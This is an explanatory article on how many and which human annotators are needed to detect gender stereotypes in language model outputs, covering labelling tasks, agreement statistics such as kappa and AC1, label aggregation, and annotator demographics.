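# How many and which annotators are needed to detect gender stereotypes in language model outputs

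## What are annotators asked to do when they look for gender stereotypes in a model's output?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text such as stories, references and advice for many people, and some of it repeats stereotypes about women and men. To find out how often this happens, researchers usually ask people, called *annotators*, to read a sample of the text and judge it. All the annotators in a study form its *pool*, and those who read a particular text form that text's *panel*, which often has only three or four members. The researchers then combine the panel's answers into a verdict or a score.

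The make-up of the panel can change an evaluation's result, because an output is counted as free of stereotypes if nobody on the panel recognises the one it contains. How many annotators an evaluation needs, and which ones, depends first on what they are asked to do. Studies give annotators different tasks, even when they describe those tasks in the same terms.

### Stereotype, bias and sexism

A gender stereotype is a generalised belief about what people of a gender are like or should be like. A text may state the belief or only imply it. Two invented model outputs illustrate the difference:

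> Women are naturally more patient than men, so ask a female colleague to train the new staff.

> Tom and Sara ran the launch together. Tom settled the budget and the schedule, and Sara made sure that everyone felt welcome.

The first output makes an explicit claim about women in general. The second describes only two people, and a real launch could have gone that way. To find the stereotype in the second output, a reader has to recognize the unstated belief that men decide and women look after feelings, and suspect that the model would have written something different with the names swapped.

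Researchers disagree on whether the second kind counts. Greco, La Quatra and colleagues (2026), in *StereoBusters at GSI:detect*, instructed language models to answer "no stereotype" when a text describes specific individuals, so the Tom and Sara example would not count. Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, used a wider notion. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write biased sentences, and one of these describes a man walking confidently into an office while a woman hesitates at the door.

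Gender bias is broader than stereotyping. Hada and colleagues defined it for their annotators as "the systematic, unequal treatment based on one's gender". Stereotypes are one form of it, along with patronising language, slang and denigration. A model that wrote longer reference letters for men than for women would be biased even if no letter contained a stereotype.

Sexism, meaning prejudice or discrimination on grounds of sex, only partly overlaps with stereotyping. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute involved in the 2026 stereotype-detection competition GSI:detect, points out that stereotypes are common in misogynistic hate speech but also occur in text without hatred, sometimes as praise, as in "Women are more patient". A crude insult aimed at one woman is sexist but may not generalise about anyone, yet the GSI:detect guidelines count sexual insults as stereotypes.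 What counts as a stereotype therefore depends partly on who writes the instructions. The guidelines list six kinds: stereotypes about family and social roles, personality, competence, physical appearance, sexuality, and behaviour in relationships.

### Why people read the text at all

Counting words takes far less effort. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models write bedtime stories from matched prompts that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They checked more than 62,000 stories against word lists. Words of "agency" (initiative, assertiveness) were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and words of "communion" (warmth, care for others) 6.7% less frequent.

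They then checked whether the word counts match what readers notice. Three annotators compared 50 daughter–son pairs, and the researchers correlated their judgements with the counts, where 1 means both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.67 for communion, 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family emphasis and 0.04 for ability, and the last three are not clearly different from zero. The career list produced only two matches in the whole sample, too few to test. The agency finding therefore describes vocabulary and is only weakly linked to what the readers saw in the stories. A GPT model also scored the same pairs with the same criteria, but its agreement with the human scores was low, between 0.18 and 0.36 on the four well-covered criteria, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

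One reason for the mismatch is that many biased sentences are subtle or use words with no negative connotation, such as "budget" and "welcome", as Hada and colleagues note. Another is that the counts in *Once Upon a Bias* cover every character in a story, so a bold dragon and a bold child add to the same total. Fill-in-the-blank test sentences such as "She is a [occupation]" avoid some of this confusion, but their structure is artificial and they provide little evidence about ordinary prose.

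Still, these comparisons use the answers of only three people as the standard. If all three overlook the same thing, a low correlation is partly due to their error, not just to flaws in the word list.

### Four ways to put the question

The simplest task is to give a yes/no label for whether a text contains a gender stereotype. According to Labruna, in *Tiz at GSI:detect*, most work on detecting gender stereotypes uses yes/no labels or a choice of categories, and typically settles disagreement by majority vote, where a text gets the label that more than half of its annotators chose. Yes/no labeling is quick and directly gives the figure that most evaluators want, the share of outputs with a stereotype.

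GSI:detect uses yes/no labels but doesn't take a majority vote. Four annotators label each text, and its score, called a *soft label*, is the share who said yes. *GSI:detect at EVALITA 2026*, the organisers' overview (Comandini, Speranza and colleagues, 2026), gives examples of texts with different scores. A comment that real women cover up and animals walk around naked scored 1. A remark that a grown child always needs a mother scored 0.50. A joke warning readers that their boyfriends would soon be off on holiday with their wives scored 0.25. The annotators disagreed on 351 of the 1,010 texts, and a majority vote would have labelled 109 of those "no stereotype" because only one annotator said yes.

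This score is the share of the four annotators who said yes. The organisers describe it as the degree to which a text is stereotypical, but the strength of a stereotype is only one reason people say yes. A mild cliché that all four annotators know scores 1, while a serious stereotype that only one has the background to recognise scores 0.25.

With a **rating scale**, each annotator scores the degree directly, say from 1 to 5. But people use scales differently. Some stay near the middle and others favor the ends, so a 4 from one annotator may mean the same as a 3 from another.

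**Pairwise choice** avoids this by showing two texts and asking which is more biased. Annotators tend to be more consistent when they compare than when they rate. But comparing every pair takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so 1,000 texts make 499,500 pairs. *Once Upon a Bias* fixed the pairs in advance and had annotators score each one from −2 (story A much more) to +2 (story B much more) on agency, warmth, ability, work and family. The annotators never had to say whether a story contained a stereotype, because the researchers infer that from the direction of the differences.

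That design suits the material, because an annotator who read one story alone and had to answer yes or no would usually have nothing to flag. In the story corpus, agency words occur 34.9 times per 1,000 words for sons and 32.1 times for daughters, a difference of less than half a word in a 150-word story. Both kinds of vocabulary appear in more than 98% of the stories.

**Best-worst scaling** gets most of the benefit of comparison at a fraction of the cost. The annotator sees four texts and picks the most biased and the least biased. If A is the most biased of A, B, C and D, and D the least, then two clicks have settled five of the six possible pairs, and only the order of B and C is still unknown. Each text appears in several sets of four, and its score is:

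score = (times chosen most biased ÷ times judged) − (times chosen least biased ÷ times judged)

Suppose annotators judge a sentence 20 times, and pick it as the most biased 12 times and as the least biased twice. Its score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.75 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Hada and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 sentences generated by GPT-3.5, with 20 annotators from the staff of Microsoft Research India. They grouped the sentences into 2,000 sets of four, with each sentence appearing in eight sets. Two or three annotators judged most sets, so each sentence's score is based on roughly 16 to 24 judgements.

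The method only ranks sentences, which is a serious limitation for detection because annotators must pick a "most biased" sentence even when all four are harmless. To count the biased sentences, someone must choose a cutoff score. Hada and colleagues chose two, 0.316 and 0.579, after inspecting the sentences by hand. The 388 sentences above the upper cutoff mostly compare men and women openly. The 248 between the two cutoffs mention gender without an explicit stereotype, or are neutral. The Tom and Sara example could easily fall in this middle band, and whether it counted as a detected stereotype would then depend on the researchers' cutoff, not on the annotators.

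### Own view or written standard

Researchers can use the same yes/no question for two different kinds of annotation, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In *descriptive* annotation, the researchers want each person's own view, as in a survey. In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators are meant to set aside their personal opinions and all apply one standard that the researchers have written down.

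They also tested how much the difference matters, using hate speech on Twitter instead of gender stereotypes in model text. Sixty annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and received detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

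| Group | Instructions | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Own feeling | 73.9% |
| Prescriptive | Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| Control | Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% |

The most important result is in the third row, where a short definition had no measurable effect on agreement. People who received one seem to have relied on their own views, like the people who were told to do so. Many annotation tasks come with a definition of a sentence or two, and on this evidence that is not enough to make them prescriptive.

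What counts as missing a stereotype depends on this distinction. Under a written standard, each text has a right answer, at least in principle. An annotator who says no to a text that meets the standard has missed a stereotype, and one who says yes to a text that doesn't has raised a false alarm. Extra annotators help by catching these mistakes. When the researchers want personal views, an annotator who sees no stereotype has made no mistake, but the survey can still miss a group of people. If women over 60 would have objected to a story and none are in the pool, the survey is incomplete, however careful each annotator was. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens of annotators per text, if not hundreds.

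Both choices have risks. A written standard reflects one set of beliefs, and if its writers overlooked a stereotype, annotators who follow the rules will miss it too. Guidelines also don't remove personal judgement. When Greco and colleagues, four native Italian speakers, relabelled 200 of the GSI:detect texts under the official guidelines, one annotator flagged far more texts than the group's later consensus did, and another flagged far fewer. Irony, missing context and comments that attacked one stereotype by using another all caused difficulty. The four also suspected that annotators may fail to see a stereotype in an opinion they share.

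Much current work combines the two approaches. Hada and colleagues gave their annotators a definition and then encouraged them to trust their instincts. GSI:detect has detailed guidelines but treats disagreement as information about different perspectives. Röttger and colleagues warn against unplanned mixtures, since the resulting labels neither reflect the range of annotators' opinions nor follow a consistent rule. GSI:detect mixes the approaches deliberately, but a score of 0.25 there could still mean either that one annotator sees the text differently or that one misread the guidelines, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

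### Who does the reading

*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compared language models' choices of "he" or "she" with human judgements of which gender a sentence leans towards. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied how models connect places such as kitchens and garages with women or men, partly using very short stories written by GPT-4.

| Study | What the annotators judged | Annotators | Reported background |
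|---|---|---|---|
| Muthukumarana and colleagues | 50 pairs of model-written children's stories | 3 | Engineering; native Sinhala speakers, fluent in English; aged 18–25 |
| Fondazione Bruno Kessler (GSI:detect) | 1,010 short Italian texts from social media and websites | 4 | Three women, one man; three master's degrees, one PhD; "sensitive to gender-related issues" |
| Greco and colleagues | 200 of the GSI:detect texts | 4 | Native Italian speakers, all co-authors |
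| Sabir and colleagues | Template sentences about occupations | 4 | Three "human subjects" and one expert |
| Su and colleagues | Characters' roles in 100 model-written stories | 2 | Linguistics researchers |

No panel has more than four members. Where the papers report education or profession, the annotators come from a university setting, and only GSI:detect gives a breakdown by gender. The annotators seem to be the people a research group can most easily reach, which is understandable because careful reading is slow and money is short. But as a result, large claims often rely on the judgments of a few similar people. For example, the prompts in *Once Upon a Bias* name 35 countries, but the human check was done by three young Sri Lankan engineers.

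The number of annotators also overstates the number of independent opinions. In *The Confidence Trap*, annotators who did not know an occupation, such as demographer, consulted the expert before answering. This reduces guessing but also spreads one person's view through the panel. In *SPAGBias*, two linguists labelled each character as leader, supporter, observer or dependent, and initially agreed on 93 of the 100 stories. GPT-4o matched their final labels in 95% of cases, and the researchers then used it to label 1,860 stories. Comparing GPT-4o with the linguists could not reveal anything that both linguists would overlook.

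GSI:detect discloses the most about its annotators and probably has the best qualified ones. Its four experts should catch more stereotypes than four people picked at random would, but their qualifications don't show whether they flag what the wider public would flag.

### Social media posts and model text

Most research on how annotators' traits affect their labels uses social media posts, usually labelled for hate speech, toxicity or sexism. Even GSI:detect, which is specifically about gender stereotypes, contains texts that people wrote. Results from such texts may not apply to language model output.

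Model text is more polite. When Su and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether men or women were more likely to be found in various places, it declined to choose about a quarter of the time. In its stories, however, it put men in the active role more often than women, at a rate of about 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women. Annotators who are quick to notice insults may be no better than others at spotting stereotypes in text like this.

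Judging a post also differs from judging a model's output. A post is one person's statement, and annotators may react to the opinion or to the person they imagine behind it. When a model writes a bedtime story, the evidence of a stereotype may come from comparing it with another story that the annotator never sees. Of the 1,010 GSI:detect texts, 405 come with background information, such as the headline that a comment responds to, whereas a model's output has a prompt, which researchers can show or hide.

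Model outputs can still have this problem. The sentences in *Fifty Shades of Bias* come from a model instructed to be biased, and the researchers revised their prompts because early attempts produced too much crude, explicit material. *The Confidence Trap* uses short template sentences. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite earlier work that found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and measures taken on longer texts, including bedtime stories.

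It is hard to say whether the social media results overstate or understate how much annotators would disagree about model output. Polite text gives people less to be offended by, so annotators might disagree less. But Röttger and colleagues report that crowd workers agree more at the extremes of a hate scale, and that collections of clear-cut cases can produce very high agreement even with minimal guidelines. Ordinary model output has few clear-cut cases. If most of its stereotypes resemble the one about Tom and Sara, the choice of annotators could matter more for model output than it does for Twitter posts.

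## What does agreement between annotators show, and what does it hide?

Most research teams check their labels by measuring how often the annotators agree. This requires only two or more annotators per text and no answer key, and reviewers expect to see the result. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed annotators tried to reach high agreement, although several doubted that it meant the labels were correct.

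A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if the result is right. Bathroom scales that always show three kilos too many are reliable but not valid. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that they have correctly identified the outputs that contain gender stereotypes, because two people can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

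### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts to which two annotators gave the same label. When one label is rare, this percentage makes agreement look better than it is. If two annotators each flag 5 of 100 outputs at random, they will still agree on about 90, because both leave most outputs unflagged.

Cohen's kappa, one of the most common statistics for two annotators, corrects for this:

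κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each answered yes or no at random, at their own usual rates. If one says yes to a share *a* of the texts and the other to a share *b*, chance agreement is a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

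The correction can be large. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the annotators who gave their own view agreed 73.9% of the time, which sounds respectable, but their kappa was only 0.20. It was 0.15 for the group with a short definition and 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines. (These are values of Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups.)

Two annotators can reach a very high kappa even though both miss the subtle stereotypes, as an invented example shows. Of 100 model outputs, 20 contain a blatant gender stereotype, 20 contain a subtle one like the Tom and Sara story, and 60 contain none. Ana and Bea, who think alike, each flag the 20 blatant stereotypes, none of the subtle ones and, by mistake, one neutral output, though not the same one. Cleo then replaces Bea. She flags the 20 blatant stereotypes, 16 of the subtle ones and one neutral output that Ana did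 not flag.

| | Ana and Bea | Ana and Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 20 |
| Only one flags | 2 | 18 |
| Neither flags | 78 | 62 |
| Observed agreement | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Chance agreement | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kappa | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Stereotypes flagged by at least one | 20 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| False alarms | 2 | 2 |

Many papers translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "almost perfect", but researchers have never settled on the thresholds, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out. On the usual scale, Ana and Bea's agreement is almost perfect and Ana and Cleo's is moderate. A team that relied on kappa would keep Bea and either drop Cleo or retrain her to label like Ana, and either way it would lose 16 stereotypes. James similarly warns that panels of similar experts may agree closely while sharing a bias.

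But suppose Cleo had flagged 16 more neutral outputs instead of the 16 subtle stereotypes. Every count in the top three rows would be the same, and so would kappa, but her 16 extra flags would all be false alarms. Kappa depends only on which annotators' labels match. To learn whether Cleo notices subtle stereotypes or flags too readily, the researchers need some outputs whose correct label they know independently, or a careful second look at the outputs that only she flagged.

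Cleo's contribution also depends on how the team combines the two annotators' flags. If an output counts as stereotyped when either annotator flags it, she raises the total from 20 to 36. If both have to flag it, the total is 20 with either partner.

### When one label is rare

Kappa is also lower when stereotypes are rare or very common, even if annotators agree equally often. If two annotators both flag 85 of 100 outputs, both pass 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each flagging five of them, they agree on 90%. Each flags 90 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. If they had both flagged 45 and both passed 45, with the same split on the other 10, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

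The statistician Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, blamed the chance term. Kappa's version assumes that annotators might have guessed on every text. Gwet assumed that they guess only on some, the ones they can't decide, and that a guess produces a match half the time. How often they guess is unknown, so he estimated it from how evenly the labels spread, as 4p(1 − p), where *p* is the average share of yes labels. That estimate is 1 when half the labels are yes and 0 when all the labels are the same. Multiplying it by one half gives the chance term of his coefficient, AC1:

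AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

In the example, *p* is 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.72 ÷ 0.82 = 0.88, twice the kappa for the same labels.

Statisticians still disagree about whether to use kappa or AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes one group that ran simulations and recommends AC1 for lopsided labels and small samples, and another that objects that AC1 rests on a different model and so measures something else. The verbal scale for kappa therefore shouldn't be applied to AC1, and switching from one to the other doesn't improve agreement between annotators.

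For finding stereotypes, both coefficients have a more practical weakness, which is that they treat agreement on yes and agreement on no alike. If yes and no are swapped in the example, the annotators both flag 5 outputs, both pass 85 and split on 10. Kappa is still 0.44 and AC1 is still 0.88, but the annotators now agree on only 5 of the 15 outputs that either flagged, compared with 85 of 95 before the swap. Ordinary model text is probably closer to the second case.

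In *BAIT* (2026), a study of news passages that can trigger biases in readers, two annotators looked for the bandwagon effect in 50 articles. One found it in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50. Kappa was 0.23. These counts imply that they marked only one article in common. AC1 for the same labels would be 0.89, but the low kappa is the better description here because the annotators found the effect in mostly different articles.

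Gwet's own example has the same feature. Two raters sort 125 people into two categories and agree on 118, all in the same category, but disagree on the other seven. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet treats the negative value as a paradox because intuition suggests high reliability. But if the common category were "no stereotype", the two annotators would have flagged seven outputs between them and never the same one. Publishing four counts next to the coefficient (outputs flagged by both annotators, only the first, only the second, and neither) avoids this problem and takes one line.

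### Panels of more than two

**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to larger panels, as long as every text has the same number of annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs whose labels match on a text, averaged over all texts. If three of four annotators label a text yes and one labels it no, three of the six pairs match. Chance agreement is calculated from the shares of yes and no labels across all texts.

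**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing labels and panels of different sizes. On a rating scale, it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Annotators can agree very little about gender bias even when they use the same definition. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) collected ratings of news articles for several kinds of bias and compared those made under the same definition. Alpha was 0.56 for political bias and 0.11 for gender bias, and the uncertainty range for gender bias included zero. Agreement may differ for model outputs.

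**Split-half reliability** suits scores, such as those from best-worst scaling, where annotators don't give each text a label of its own. The researchers randomly divide the judgements on each text into two halves, compute a score from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. They usually repeat this with many random splits and take the average. Since half a panel is less stable than a whole one, they can then estimate the reliability of a larger panel with the Spearman–Brown formula:

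R(k) = k × R(1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

Here R(1) is the reliability of a single annotator and R(k) is the reliability of the average of *k* annotators. (With *k* set to 2 and the correlation between two halves of a panel used as R(1), the formula gives the reliability of the whole panel.) If single annotators correlate at 0.5, the average of five has a reliability of 0.83, so a score can be highly repeatable even when individuals agree only moderately. Adding annotators makes the average repeatable just as quickly when they all overlook the same thing.

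Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found two panels that were each reliable but measured different things. Three experts and, separately, five crowd workers had scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The summaries were written by 16 automatic systems and rated for quality, not stereotypes. For coherence, the average expert score had a reliability of 0.79 and the average crowd score 0.83, but the correlation between the two averages was 0.04. It did not exceed 0.07 on any of the four criteria.

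The crowd workers' scores varied noticeably with the news article being summarized, so they weren't answering at random. But the scores hardly depended on which system had written the summary, which made them almost useless for comparing systems, despite their reliability of 0.83. The study doesn't establish that the experts were right, but it does show that the two panels are not interchangeable, which the reliability figures did not reveal.

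The same data show how much procedure affects agreement. The experts scored everything twice and could see each other's earlier scores the second time. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers, who never saw anyone else's scores, had an alpha of 0.49. A researcher choosing the panel with higher agreement would have picked the crowd after the experts' first round and the experts after their second.

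Teams also make choices that raise agreement but capture less of what they wanted to measure. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, including remarks that sexualise women. The researcher's team struggled to agree on individual sentences, so it switched to labelling longer passages. A remark made three times in one exchange then counted only once, although the researcher thought repetition was part of what influences listeners.

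### What low agreement can mean

Harvey and colleagues used their interviews and a review of 132 publications to trace annotation problems to five sources. All five can affect how annotators label the Tom and Sara story. An annotator may be tired and skim it (*error*). The guidelines may not explain whether a story about two individuals can contain a stereotype (*ambiguity*). Annotators may be unable to judge the story alone, because they need to see what the model writes when the names are swapped (*impossibility*). They may hold different beliefs about what is normal at work (*subjectivity*). Or the answers may come from the wrong kind of annotator for the question, as when a team wants human opinions and a worker pastes in a chatbot's answers (*identity*).

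Each source of disagreement calls for a different remedy, and confusing them does harm. Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which managers blamed widespread disagreement on bad work and refused to pay many annotators, though the task itself was the more likely cause.

Carelessness is the easiest to test for. Researchers can hide texts with an obvious answer among the others, or show an annotator the same text again weeks later. The second check measures *test-retest reliability* and is particularly useful for subjective tasks, since someone with a firm but unusual view will repeat it, while someone who is guessing often won't. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that reported it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language technology.

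Patterns in the answers also help separate careless annotation from real ambiguity. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark about understanding implied meaning, flags annotators who choose the same emotion for more than 80% of scenarios, or who label a scenario joyful and then rate it strongly negative. The 80% rule would need changing for stereotypes, because an attentive annotator may correctly find none in most outputs. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators of political text in Setswana, a southern African language, confused "negative" and "neutral" throughout the project, which the researchers attribute to indirect criticism that falls between the two labels. In later batches the annotators began to disagree across every pair of labels, and the researchers attribute this to declining care.

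Teams run a pilot to rule out unclear instructions as the cause of disagreement. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 samples, and the researchers revised the guidelines wherever questions came up. Five people then labelled each text. The researchers argue that the remaining disagreement is real because all five chose different labels in only about 1% of cases. This is weak evidence, because five people picking at random from five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. The Röttger experiment is a better model because it gave comparable groups different instructions and measured the change.

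Researchers can ask annotators about the disagreement that remains. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic comments, annotators reviewed the cases where they had differed. Some differences were mistakes, and in other cases an annotator accepted that a colleague's different answer was equally correct. Annotators had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After correcting mistakes and setting aside the cases where both answers were right, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

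Counting each annotator's yes labels shows whether some apply a label more often than others. One of the *BAIT* annotators found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. They may see the same things in the articles but have different thresholds for calling them bias. If annotators differ by group, statistical models can help. *NUTMEG* (2025) jointly estimates how competent each annotator is and whether whole groups consistently label differently, so that a minority view doesn't automatically count as incompetence.

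### A test case: sexism in three Arabic dialects

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) combined several of these checks. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments written by people, not models, in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, from videos on subjects such as marriage, work and dress. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and a woman aged 20 to 31, labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. They were looking for sexism in general, though the definition included reinforcing stereotypes about women. All three had to be nationals of the dialect's country, born there and still living there.

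That strict rule followed a first pilot that required only residence and let in people whose labels differed sharply from the rest. The rule makes sense for a study of how a community judges sexism. It also shows that a team can raise agreement by deciding who belongs in the pool.

The annotators were careful. On 450 hidden comments with clear answers, each annotator was right at least 95% of the time, and when they saw a comment again, they repeated their label 93% of the time on average. They still disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Fleiss' kappa (0.53) and AC1 (0.56) were close because the labels were fairly balanced.

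Much of the disagreement seems to come from annotators having different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. Across the nine annotators, the share of comments labelled sexist ranged from 32.4% to 55.3%. The three Egyptians were within 4 percentage points of each other, while the three Moroccans, who all read the same comments, differed by up to 22 points. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest this explanation, but they add that the hidden comments were clear cases and so couldn't test how annotators judge borderline ones.

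### What merging the labels removes

The rule for merging a panel's labels has a large effect on the result. Applied to the Arabic comments, three rules give three very different amounts of sexism:

| A comment counts as sexist if | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| all three annotators say so | 24.3% |
| at least two say so (majority vote) | 42.3% |
| at least one says so | 58.4% |

Reporting only the middle figure would conceal the other two. It would also count 16.1% of the comments, roughly 1,080, as "not sexist" although one careful native speaker had flagged each one. Some of these are close to the subject of gender stereotypes. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined comments that automatic detectors had got wrong and found 19 that made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". In 14 of the 19, one of the three annotators had flagged the comment. They examined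 only the detectors' mistakes, so the finding doesn't show how common such comments are in the whole collection.

The merged label also distorts the evaluation of detectors. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models that they had trained on the labels. The models disagreed with the merged label on 30–45% of the comments that had divided the annotators, and on 9–23% of the others. On a divided comment, one of the three annotators also disagrees with the merged label, so an annotator picked at random would have an error rate of 33%. Much of the models' measured error on these comments therefore depends on which side happened to have two votes.

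Overall scores also hid that the models made opposite mistakes. On a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to both labels, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and the better of the Arabic models, AraBERT, 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments, including more than half of those that only one annotator had flagged. Its distinctive false alarms included 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice, 23 of which no annotator had flagged. The Arabic models missed too many stereotypes, especially generalisations buried in longer comments and statements about the proper roles of men and women. All three annotators had flagged 35 of the 73 comments that both Arabic models missed and GPT-5.6 Terra caught. For someone choosing a tool to find gender stereotypes, this difference matters more than the 0.03 gap in scores.

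A soft label, the share of annotators who said yes, keeps some of the disagreement that a majority vote removes. Rosso, Taulé and colleagues report in *FairTransNLP* that detectors trained on soft labels perform clearly better than those trained on single labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga, however, found no clear change in how well their models predicted the majority label. Training on soft labels mostly brought the predictions closer to the annotators' answers on divided comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. Scoring may explain some of the conflict. One scoring method in the 2023 edition of EXIST, one of the competitions behind the claim by Rosso and colleagues, compared predictions with the spread of annotators' answers, and a detector that outputs only yes or no scores badly by that method.

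A soft label still doesn't show which annotators gave which labels. Suppose two women and two men label an output and the result is 0.50. Both women may have flagged it and both men passed it, or one woman and one man may have flagged it. Over hundreds of outputs, the first pattern would mean that the verdict depends on the mix of the panel, while the second would mean that the outputs are borderline for everyone. Readers can tell which pattern occurred only if the results for women and men are reported separately.

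But reporting results separately requires enough people in each group. The Arabic study had one woman per dialect, so a "women's rate" for Moroccan Arabic would be one woman's rate. Soft labels from panels of three or four are also coarse, because they can take only four or five values and a single vote decides whether a text counts as disputed.

### One label or several

A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a moderator deciding whether to remove a post, cannot act on a value of 0.50. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their texts were truly ambiguous but still needed one label for each, because the next step in their work required it. Röttger and colleagues stress that a single standard also has the advantage of putting the belief it encodes in writing, so outsiders can read it, dispute it and hold someone to it. Under such a standard,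 disagreement means that the guidelines, or how people apply them, need fixing.

One reason to keep disagreement between annotators is that several answers may be reasonable. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term *human label variation* to cover real disagreement, subjectivity and texts with more than one plausible reading, and argued that discarding this variation harms every later stage, from training to evaluation. A majority vote will also usually miss a stereotype that only a third of annotators recognise, and adding more annotators makes a miss more likely.

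Enforceability is a good argument for a written standard but a weak one for majority voting. When three people give their personal views and two say no, the resulting label comes with no rule that anyone could cite or apply to the next output, and a different three people might have reversed it. Majority voting makes more sense when all annotators apply the same detailed guidelines, because a dissenting vote is then more likely to be a mistake.

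Keeping every label preserves mistakes as well as opinions. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work that tries to represent different annotators' views, includes inattention and poor task design among the reasons labels vary. Individual labels are therefore worth keeping only if the researchers have also run checks to distinguish careless labels from sincere ones.

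A team can do both if it stores the individual labels before combining them. Frenda and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the approach, in which researchers collect and analyse individual labels, from a strong form, in which they also use them to train or test models. Even the weak form lets a team later calculate a majority vote, a soft label, a rate for each group, or a list of every output that at least one person flagged. A team that keeps only the majority labels can't recover the rest. A developer screening a model before release might send every output with even a single flag to a second reader, and use a stricter rule for the rate it publishes.

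## Does an annotator's gender or ethnicity change what gets flagged?

Many researchers expect women to notice more gender stereotypes than men, because women are often the target and have had more practice recognising them. Some teams therefore make a point of recruiting women. Bazaid and Zubiaga required at least one woman among the three annotators for each Arabic dialect, and Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, hired only women to label EDOS, an English dataset of sexism on social media.

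There is also good reason to expect little difference. Most people in a society know its common stereotypes, whether or not they believe them, and girls and boys grow up hearing the same ones. For example, a man can recognise the idea that women should be pleasant even if no stranger has ever told him to smile.

None of the main studies of this question used text that a language model wrote.

### Women and men in the EXIST data

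Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test, in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. They analysed 6,920 tweets (3,260 in English and 3,660 in Spanish) from the 2024 edition of EXIST, the sexism-detection competition. Six people had labelled each tweet as sexist or not, and the 725 annotators had given their gender, age, ethnicity, education and country.

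The simplest analysis, which pools all of the roughly 41,500 labels, shows that women flagged very slightly more than men, and the difference was highly statistically significant. But pooling treats each label as independent evidence even though each annotator supplied dozens, so one woman who flags nearly everything counts as dozens of women.

A *mixed-effects model* avoids this by giving every tweet and every annotator a term of their own:

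log-odds of a flag = effects of the annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region + this tweet's tendency to attract flags + this annotator's tendency to flag

In this model, which also includes a term for the tweet's language, women's odds of flagging a tweet were about 6% higher than men's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is larger than the 2% from the pooled analysis, but the uncertainty grew far more because the comparison now depends on about 650 people rather than 41,500 labels.

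The difference between women and men was not statistically significant, but the data leave room for a modest gap in either direction. A wide gap is unlikely. Individual annotators varied a great deal in how readily they flagged tweets, and a rough calculation from the published variance suggests that women's odds of flagging a tweet could be anywhere from 25% lower to 50% higher than men's. If a typical man has a 50% chance of flagging some tweet, a similar woman's chance could be between about 43% and 60%.

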